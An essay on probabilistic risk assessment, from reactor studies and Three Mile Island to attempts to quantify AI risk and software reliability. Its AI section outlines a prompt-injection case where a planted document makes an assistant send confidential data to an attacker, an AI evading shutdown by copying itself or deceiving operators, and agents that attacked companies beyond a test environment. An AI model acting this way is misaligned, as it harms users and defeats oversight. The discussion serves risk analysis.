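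American commercial reactors had never had a core melt like the ones in the study, but the large ones had run for only about 300 reactor-years at the time. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no melts in that period. Experience could rule out rates much higher than 1 in 100, but the evidence for a rate as low as 1 in 20,000 came from the calculation.

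### What the Lewis review found

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study's summary made its conclusions seem more certain than they were. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the study's figure for core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of 5 in either direction, was too small.

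One of the reviewers' examples was the chance that three neighboring control rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods failed independently, three would fail together once in a trillion times. If 1% of single-rod failures were part of a general failure, the figure would be one in a million. Rasmussen's team took these as lower and upper bounds, multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. An ordinary average of the same two bounds gives about one in two million, which is 500 times as high, and the data gave no basis for choosing one way of averaging over the other.

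Lewis and colleagues also found that the study overstated some of the risk. It gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved the core at Browns Ferry. But they did not accept that fires and earthquakes contributed almost nothing to the risk, and they objected to extrapolating from two reactors to 100. At Peach Bottom, one of the two, an automatic pump shutoff cut the calculated chance of a melt in one type of accident by a factor of 10, but many other boiling-water reactors lacked this shutoff.

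In the industry's reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, so reactors were safer than it claimed. But the company also thought that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Rasmussen probably agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty.

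In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the agency did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The NRC still let its staff use PRA to compare accident sequences where the data were good enough.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, at 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant. The reactor shut down as designed. The backup pumps started, but their water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should have, but then it stuck open.

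A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. A misleading gauge made the operators think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactive material reached the public.

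Rasmussen's team had not listed this sequence. They had studied a Westinghouse reactor at Surry, while the one at Three Mile Island was a Babcock & Wilcox design with different steam generators. Bartel notes that their analysis of Surry also included no sequence in which operators misread a gauge and turned off pumps they needed.

They had, however, seen the general danger, finding that small leaks, ordinary upsets and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that licensing focused on. They also found that the containment would often limit the harm from a melted core. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were giving the smaller failures and mistakes enough priority.

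There had also been a warning from an operating plant. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had the same type of reactor as Three Mile Island, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the open valve in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The accident greatly improved PRA's reputation. In 1982 the NRC published a study that used the method to examine past failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how analysts screened 19,400 reports of events from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 that could have led to a core damage accident. They judged 52 of these significant, with Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

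### Safety goals and risk-informed rules

Once a regulator can calculate a risk, it has to decide how much is acceptable. The NRC set two safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. These limits came to about 5 in 10 million per year for early deaths and 2 in a million per year for fatal cancers.

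Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of low doses of radiation, so the NRC also adopted a simpler benchmark. A plant with a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year is probably safe enough to meet the goals.

The agency then repeated Rasmussen's study with 15 more years of data. *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, and mostly found lower risks than in 1975. This time the NRC published a draft in 1989 and had a special committee review it. NRC records show that Rasmussen was a member.

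The most useful result came from the Zion plant in Illinois, which had an estimated core damage frequency of about 1 in 3,000 per year. This was the highest of the five plants, largely because several safety functions depended on one cooling water system. The owner made changes that reduced the estimate to roughly a fifth of that. The NRC warned readers to be careful with any estimate below 1 in 100,000 per year because of the remaining uncertainties in the method. Two of the five plants had estimates below that.

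The NRC gradually brought PRA into its rules. A 1988 regulation required plants to be able to cope with a total blackout, which Rasmussen's team had identified as a major risk 13 years earlier. In 1995 the NRC decided to use PRA in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement deterministic rules and defense in depth. Guidance from 1998 sets out how much risk a change to a plant may add. An increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small, and the NRC will consider increases up to ten times that size if the plant's total core damage frequency is low enough.

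A 1991 maintenance rule may have done the most good. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecturer, who is otherwise critical of PRA, credits the method with directing inspectors to the maintenance faults most likely to cause trouble. American reactors were available 65 to 70% of the time in the 1980s and are now available more than 90% of the time. Growing experience and better management probably also contributed to this increase.

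### The sequence that nobody lists

A sequence that is missing from a PRA adds nothing to the total, so the calculation treats its probability as zero. The uncertainty range doesn't account for the omission, because it covers only the sequences on the list.

The pumps that circulate a reactor's cooling water have seals, and in many plants the seals need cooling themselves. During a blackout they can overheat and leak, so the core may lose its water even though the steam pump is working. The NRC listed this among the failures that analysts had come to recognize since 1975. Suppose that the seals fail in 1 blackout in 5 in the example above, and that the plant then has no way to replace the lost water. This adds

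0.03 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0000054

which raises the total from 3 to 8.4 in a million. More data on generators and steam pumps would have made the original answer more precise, but it would still have been wrong.

The NRC study acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" it had included every important sequence, but judged it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk much. Lewis and colleagues wrote that a mathematically complete list was impossible even in principle, and that an analyst could at best show, with reasonable assurance, that the omissions were small.

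Some omissions are systematic. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that PRAs assumed plants had no design faults, always followed the safety rules and suffered no damage from aging, while inspectors were finding more than a thousand violations a year. PRAs also assumed the reactor vessel could never fail, although embrittled steel was one reason the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had closed.

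The NRC's outside advisers replied in 2000 that ignoring PRA's benefits would be "a disservice to the nation". They also noted that the critic had worked from summaries without seeing the full PRAs, and said the agency should make the full versions easier for the public to get. Their criticism of the evidence is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. Actual failure rates reflect some of the effects of bad maintenance, but not design faults that have yet to cause a failure.

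Experts still disagree about how complete the lists are. The MIT lecturer says that most major reactor accidents followed paths that the PRA models of the time did not include. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, told an NRC audience in 2015 that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and got their frequencies "more or less right".

Much of this disagreement is about how specific a sequence has to be. Rasmussen's team had Three Mile Island on their list if "small leak, followed by operator error" counts as a sequence, but not if the sequence has to include the valve light and the misleading gauge. A broad category is enough for deciding what to research. But to estimate a frequency, an analyst has to know how the operators would go wrong and how often, which depends on such details.

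### Counting the accidents that have happened

By late 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. The observed rate of core damage depends on which accidents and reactors one counts.

| What to count | Core damage accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and each of the three melted cores at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
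| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The five melted cores plus Fermi 1 near Detroit (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Three Mile Island only, among American reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

There are arguments for each way of counting. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they were not independent, but people who live near a plant with three reactors face the risk from all of them. Fermi 1 and the Saint-Laurent reactors were types that are now rare, and only part of their fuel melted. Chernobyl's design could not have been licensed in the United States. But if we exclude every accident that today's plants are now protected against, we will soon have none left to count.

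All of these rates are higher than WASH-1400's 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000, but there have been so few accidents that chance could explain some of the difference. If Fukushima's three meltdowns count as independent accidents, there have been five accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700, which excludes the WASH-1400 estimate. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, which includes it. The American record alone is even less informative, because one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any rate from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900.

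The MIT lecturer also compares rates of large radioactive releases and finds a bigger gap. PRAs put their frequency at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, while the historical rate was about 3 in 10,000 for all reactors and 1 in 1,000 for boiling-water reactors. The boiling-water figure comes entirely from Fukushima, so it depends heavily on one tsunami. Even so, bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because most PRAs covered earthquakes and floods poorly or not at all.

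### Whether anyone can check the answer

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) and *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can validate claims of such extreme reliability. To be 95% sure that core damage happens less than once in a million reactor-years, we would need about three million reactor-years without core damage. The world has a little over 400 reactors, so this would take about 7,000 years, and the reactors would have to stay the same throughout.

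Tests can't fill the gap, Downer argues, because engineers must judge in advance which features of the real world a test should reproduce. Airliners are extremely reliable too, but people know this because similar planes have flown an enormous number of hours and investigators have learned from many crashes. When a reactor melts down, the industry's defenders tend to say that the design was unusual, that someone broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem. Each excuse may be true, but if defenders always find one, no accident can count against the calculation.

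Downer is right about the total. Agreement between studies is also weak evidence that the total is correct. German analysts studying their Biblis plant got results similar to Rasmussen's, but they used similar methods and might have overlooked the same things.

Parts of the calculation can be checked, though. Grid failures, generator starts and pump repairs happen often enough to count, and near misses show whether accidents begin the way analysts expect. After a test found that the shutdown system at a boiling-water reactor in Germany was broken, NRC staff used that one case to estimate how often such systems would fail when needed. Their estimate was four or five times the figure in WASH-1400.

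Defenders of PRA also reply that its main purpose is to find and rank weak points, and a ranking can be right when the total is wrong. If the grid in the example fails ten times as often as the analysts thought, all three cut sets become ten times as likely, and operator error still accounts for half the risk. WASH-1400 found that the largest contributor to core melt at Surry was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow only one way. Owners of similar plants had dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review. That improvement did not depend on whether the true core melt rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

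This is a good defense of using PRA, but not of every use. A ranking includes only the problems on the list, so an owner may spend years on the second-worst problem because nobody has thought of the worst. And some decisions do rely on the total. According to the MIT lecturer, developers of small reactors want to shrink their emergency planning zones to the plant fence, arguing that an accident is very unlikely. NuScale Power calculated that equipment failure would cause one core damage accident per three billion years in its small reactor at full power. That rate is about 30,000 times lower than the level at which the NRC began urging caution in 1990.

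### What the calculation needs

PRA works as well as it does for reactors because of four features of the technology:

- **The parts are separable.** A valve does much the same thing in one plant as in another, and engineers can trace what it affects. Where parts share a power supply or a room, analysts can usually find the connection and include it.
- **There are many similar parts.** Nobody needs to melt a thousand cores to learn how often diesel generators fail, because plants have hundreds of generators and keep testing them.
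- **The bad outcome has a definition.** Analysts can agree on whether a core has overheated, and they can work backward from it.
- **The list is nearly complete.** Physics helps a great deal here. Rasmussen's team knew where the radioactive material was, that a large release required the fuel to melt, and that fuel melts only if it makes more heat than the cooling removes. They still missed things, but they knew where to look.

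*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) states that nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor can fail in advance, and that this can't be done for frontier AI. The history of reactors suggests that engineers achieved this only partly, after decades of work and several accidents.

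## Attempts to calculate AI risk in the same way

Several groups have tried to calculate AI risk anyway. They start from what an AI system can do, or from what an attacker would have to do with it, because they have no equivalent of a reactor's diagram of pumps and valves. They use much of the method of reactor probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but most of their numbers come from expert judgment.

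### Hazards without a parts list

Wisakanto and colleagues call their method "PRA for AI". They index hazards under four headings:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as making plans.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as how to find flaws in software.
- Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- Impact domains are where the harm ends up: individuals, society or the natural world.

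The index has five levels, from these headings down to individual hazards. Assessors have to add their own hazards at the lowest level, because Wisakanto and colleagues think nobody can list every way AI could cause harm.

Assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and ask what new harms become possible if everything else stays the same. For instance, a system with enough planning ability could start to manipulate people in sophisticated ways. Assessors also look at combinations, since knowledge of hacking is more dangerous in a system that has access to other computers. They consider harm from both failure and success, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from systems that do something harmful very well, which ordinary tests for errors would miss.

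Next, the assessor traces each hazard to a harm, either forward from the hazard, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. In one of their examples, an AI assistant adds outside documents to its reference files. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends confidential data to the attacker. Tracing these steps shows several points where a company could block the attack, so it is useful even before anyone estimates a probability.

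For the probability, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a short formula:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Assessors assign each risk a band, often covering a factor of ten or more, rather than a single number. They combine likelihood with severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, on a ten-level scale. Wide bands reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, but multiplying three tenfold bands produces a range that spans a factor of a thousand. That may be enough to tell a common risk from a remote one, but it is too imprecise to check a company against a limit like the NRC's benchmark for core damage.

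AI risk assessment keeps the trees, the multiplication and the habit of writing down every assumption from reactor PRA, but not the failure rates. An AI assessor makes an estimate using a scale with reference examples instead of equipment test records. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this because they want to cover many kinds of risk, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

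### A ransomware attack, worked through

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, studies fewer scenarios in more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out its method. For each scenario, SaferAI multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. It first estimates the risk without AI and then asks how AI would change each factor.

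*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one described most fully, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger groups. That total is partly a guess. They assumed that 200 of the affiliates were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, which left 80. An industry statistic suggested that 40% of these both stole and encrypted data, which left 32. According to a survey, about 29% of attacks began with a software flaw, which left about 10 gangs.

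Three methods gave different estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts a year. The estimate was 150 based on the gang's working hours, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a gang would need to stay motivated. The final estimate was 200.

An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The ranges below are meant to hold the true value 90% of the time.

| Factor | Most likely | Range | Some of the reasons given |
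|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 | Industry reports and assumptions |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 | Working hours, past successes |
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% | Attackers pick flaws that are easy to exploit |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | About half of companies have advanced detection software |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | Only 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor login |
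| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% | Hard to distinguish from normal activity |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | Some companies keep isolated backups |
| Collect files | 90% | 75–95% | Few small companies encrypt their data |
| Control the attack remotely | 90% | 80–100% | Few companies restrict outgoing traffic |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% | Few defenses against it |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% | Good backups can defeat it |
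| Get paid | 30% | 15–50% | Many victims refuse |

The steps up to encryption have a combined chance of 6.4%. With 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, that gives about 128 successful attacks a year, and about 38 ransoms. If each victim paid the $100,000 or so that these gangs hope for, the total would be about $3.8 million a year, before the cost of repairing the damage. (This uses only the most likely values. Murray and colleagues run a simulation that repeatedly draws random values from the ranges.)

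If the errors are independent, the formula used for the blackout example would give a 90% range for the number of successful attacks of about a factor of 11 in either direction. The number of gangs accounts for more than half of that uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale.

Some of the inputs are less certain than their ranges suggest. The estimate of 350 attempts assumes that each person in a gang carries out three or four successful attacks a year. This is based partly on the ransomware group LockBit, whose 190 affiliates attacked more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per affiliate per year. But Murray and colleagues elsewhere define an affiliate as the whole gang. If LockBit's affiliates were gangs of ten, the same arithmetic gives about 35 attempts per gang, which is below the bottom of the range. However, American court cases against two individual members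 fit the higher figure better. Readers can find this problem only because Murray and colleagues published their calculations. The paper gives this kind of criticism as a reason for using numbers.

### How test scores change the estimate

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to represent AI capability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which pay people to report flaws. The researchers matched each factor in the scenario to one of the benchmarks and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

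They then asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that criminals had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and to estimate things like how many gangs there would be and how often they would get into the network. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates, with a range and a reason for each. To save time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Once the estimates are collected, anyone can look up a new AI model's benchmark scores, insert the matching estimates and rerun the simulation.

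This is a clever way to connect an evaluation to a harm, but it depends on how solving a given puzzle changes the number of ransomware gangs, and nobody has data on that. The benchmarks also don't test social skills, so puzzles have to serve as a proxy for the ability to pressure a victim into paying. The scale ends at the hardest task, so an AI model that can only just solve it gets the same estimate as one that is far more capable. Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, using leading scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and models have improved a great deal since then.

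Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chance that each step would succeed, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no obvious limit. The disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the task. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI.

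For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts, including a malware engineer and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were usually close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

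Judging by the reasons the simulated experts gave, much of the disagreement is about what keeps people out of ransomware. An AI that supplies technical skill could create many new gangs if lack of skill is the main obstacle, but it would create few if the main obstacles are money, criminal contacts and fear of arrest. A survey of people who considered this kind of crime and decided against it would probably do more to settle the question than another benchmark, though it would be hard to run.

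The AI of late 2025 raised the calculated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two: espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation from the simulated experts was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the language model that simulated them also produced narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values that pull up an average. Part of the apparent drop in risk came from those narrower ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and this effect supports their advice.

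### Calculating whether a threshold has been crossed

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, and compared SaferAI's method with one that some of them had developed earlier. Their own method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and arrows show what affects what. Each box has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the boxes that feed into it. When new evidence changes the estimate for one box, the estimates for connected boxes change too.

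SaferAI also represents its scenarios as simple Bayesian networks, but each covers one type of attack and estimates the annual damage. Jackson and colleagues' network covers the wider situation, including defenses, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit. Crossing that limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The limit resembles a capability threshold, but it applies to the level of danger rather than a test score.

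A box's probability table grows quickly with the number of inputs. Someone has to supply 8 probabilities for a box with three yes-or-no inputs, and 1,024 for a box with ten. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Analysts can keep the numbers manageable by treating the steps as independent, as most current risk models do, but this can badly understate the risk. Suppose that half of all gangs are skilled and always succeed at two steps, while the rest always fail at both. Each step then succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of passing both, but the true figure is 50%. AI makes this worse, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. (Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of each step given success at the one before, which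 deals with some of the problem.)

The workshop's participants expected to need several risk models, as weather forecasters do. Two calculations might give very different estimates of the annual damage and still show the same defense preventing the most damage. Participants also doubted that more detail would help while the data were so poor, since it could make a guess look precise.

### What there is to check the estimates against

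Cybercrime offers the most data. According to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, researchers had used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to find which steps of an attack AI makes cheaper. But calculating a failure rate requires counting failed attacks, which criminals rarely publicize and victims often don't disclose. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped someone exploit them. Estimating what the damage would have been without AI will also become harder as more criminals use it.

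The lack of recent biological weapons attacks gives only an upper bound on the historical risk, and is little help in estimating the effect of a new AI model. Researchers can run uplift studies, in which some novices attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one. These studies can test one step in a scenario, but not whether someone who succeeds in a laboratory would go on to attack anyone.

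Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can fully validate a calculation of catastrophic risk without waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. But analysts can check parts of the calculation, as they can for reactors. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in ransomware damage and the damage barely changes, something in the calculation is wrong.

### Whether anyone can close the list

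Better data would not fix a list with important items missing. The argument that this rules out PRA for general-purpose AI goes like this:

1. PRA can estimate a system's total risk only if analysts can specify the ways it could fail in advance.
2. People can use a general-purpose AI model for things nobody has thought of, so analysts can't specify all its failures in advance.
3. Therefore, PRA can't estimate the total risk of a general-purpose AI model.

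Lists of possible reactor failures were incomplete too, and PRA still made plants safer. But reactor designs change slowly, so adding an unexpected failure to the list improves it for decades. With AI, new abilities may create new kinds of failure faster than analysts can list them. Nobody seems to have measured this, although someone could check what share of each year's serious incidents were on the previous year's list. If that share rose over time, the first premise would matter much less.

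Another reply is that analysts can list the few outcomes that would be catastrophic, even if they can't list every path to them. Reactor PRA does this with core damage, because every path to it involves overheated fuel. Some AI risks also have steps that every path must include. An attacker preparing a biological attack still has to obtain the organism, produce enough of it and release it, however they use AI. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that relies on such steps. They suppose, for example, that AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. They can then estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become without knowing what anyone typed into the AI model.

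This works less well for loss of control. An AI system that wanted to avoid shutdown could copy itself, deceive its operators or persuade someone to help, and no physical step is necessary to every route. Analysts also have no large-scale case from which to learn the usual route. Listing the outcome still helps in deciding what to defend, but it doesn't give an analyst a frequency to multiply.

Khlaaf rejects the second premise's assumption that the thing to assess is a general-purpose model. In a 2023 report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf proposed borrowing the concept of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. A manufacturer might state that its car can drive itself only on highways in good weather, and assess the risks under those conditions. Similarly, a hospital might use an AI model only to sort letters among 12 departments. The main failure would then be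 sending a letter to the wrong department. The hospital could count how often that happens and work out which mistakes would hurt a patient.

The limit on what the AI model can do has to be enforced. If ordinary software accepts only 12 possible answers from the model, the model can't do much else. A written statement of intended use is much weaker protection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies although they were supposed to stay inside a test environment. Khlaaf's approach also helps the hospital more than the developer, which sells the same AI model to millions of other people for other purposes. Criminals won't follow the intended use, and loss of control can begin before the developer has chosen one.

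The argument therefore rules out estimating a frontier model's total risk, but not estimating the risk of particular uses or comparing defenses. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current estimates as lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A regulator could use a lower bound to refuse a license if the risk from the covered scenarios alone exceeded the acceptable level, but not to grant one, because the omitted scenarios could add to the risk.

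SaferAI's estimate may not be a lower bound. Its calculations assume that criminals have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't adapt. Nobody knows whether these assumptions raise the estimate more than the omitted scenarios lower it.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code leaves companies to work out how a model could lead to each of these outcomes.

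Signatories must model each risk and estimate its probability and severity using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't say what those methods are, and that experts don't agree on them. The estimate doesn't have to be a number, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider precise figures infeasible or inappropriate in some cases. They cite Britain's National Risk Register, which places dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

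California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release new frontier models. The Act doesn't require them to calculate a probability for these risks or keep it below a state limit.

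Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that the law lets companies design their own methods and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. They see this as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It can work that way only if companies disclose enough for someone else to repeat the assessment. If a company only calls a risk "low", outsiders have little to question, whereas SaferAI's ransomware scenario states the number of gangs, which they can dispute.

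## How reactor regulators treat software and machine learning

When companies first asked to let computers shut reactors down, nuclear regulators found that nobody could say with much confidence how rarely the software would fail. They had to decide how far to trust it anyway. This problem is milder for a shutdown program than for an AI model, because the program is far smaller and people can read every line of it.

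### A part that doesn't wear out

A pump fails because a bearing wears down or a seal dries out. Engineers can count such failures in hundreds of similar pumps and expect the next one to fail at about the same rate. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli point out in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are there from the start and remain throughout its life.

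A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. The uncertainty is about when that input will turn up. A program therefore has a failure rate that depends on where people use it. Littlewood (2000) notes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and crash often at another.

One program's failure record doesn't predict the next program's failures, as it would for pumps, because pumps wear in similar ways but each program has its own mistakes. The developer's track record doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered someone who starts with no opinion of a development method and then sees it succeed in all of n projects. That person should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2)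 chance of success. After eight successes the chance is 90%, which is far too low for a reactor.

Running extra copies of a program doesn't protect against a bug in it. The computer protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear plant on the east coast of England, has four channels and acts when two of them signal danger. This protects well against a burnt-out chip. But if all four channels run the same program, a bug that makes one fail to respond to a dangerous reading will affect the others too. For such bugs, β in the beta-factor model used for pumps (the share of failures that affect all copies at once) would be close to 100%.

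A programmer also cannot add a safety margin the way an engineer can thicken a pipe wall when unsure how much pressure it will face. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is because software fails on unusual combinations of events, rather than when a single quantity such as pressure gets too high.

### 46,000 tests without a failure

Testers can still run the finished program and count. If it fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the true rate is no worse than p, they need enough passes to bring this chance down to 1%:

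n ≈ ln(100)/p ≈ 4.6/p

Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. If the program fails and someone fixes it, the fix may introduce a worse bug. Littlewood says the cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count.

The tests also have to resemble real use, with each kind of demand occurring about as often as it would in the plant. Testing 46,000 variations of a broken pipe would reveal little about how the program handles a failed pump. Reactor engineers can meet this condition fairly well because they can simulate the plant and know what kinds of demands the program will face.

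If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, a shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands will fail about once in 10,000 years. Aircraft controls work continuously, so they have to be much more reliable. Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

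Long debugging doesn't solve the problem. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In records from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of use.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident a failure-free record should make someone who had no earlier opinion of the program. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, that gives a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. Someone who starts with a high opinion of the program will get a higher probability, but needs separate evidence to support that opinion.

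### Programs that fail together

If one program isn't reliable enough, a company could have several teams each write their own version, then use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they failed independently, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in the 1980s. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed in those million tests, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the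 time.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of them.

Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in theory but can give different answers after a computer rounds the numbers. In the early analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't have been the reason.

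Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs written separately will fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

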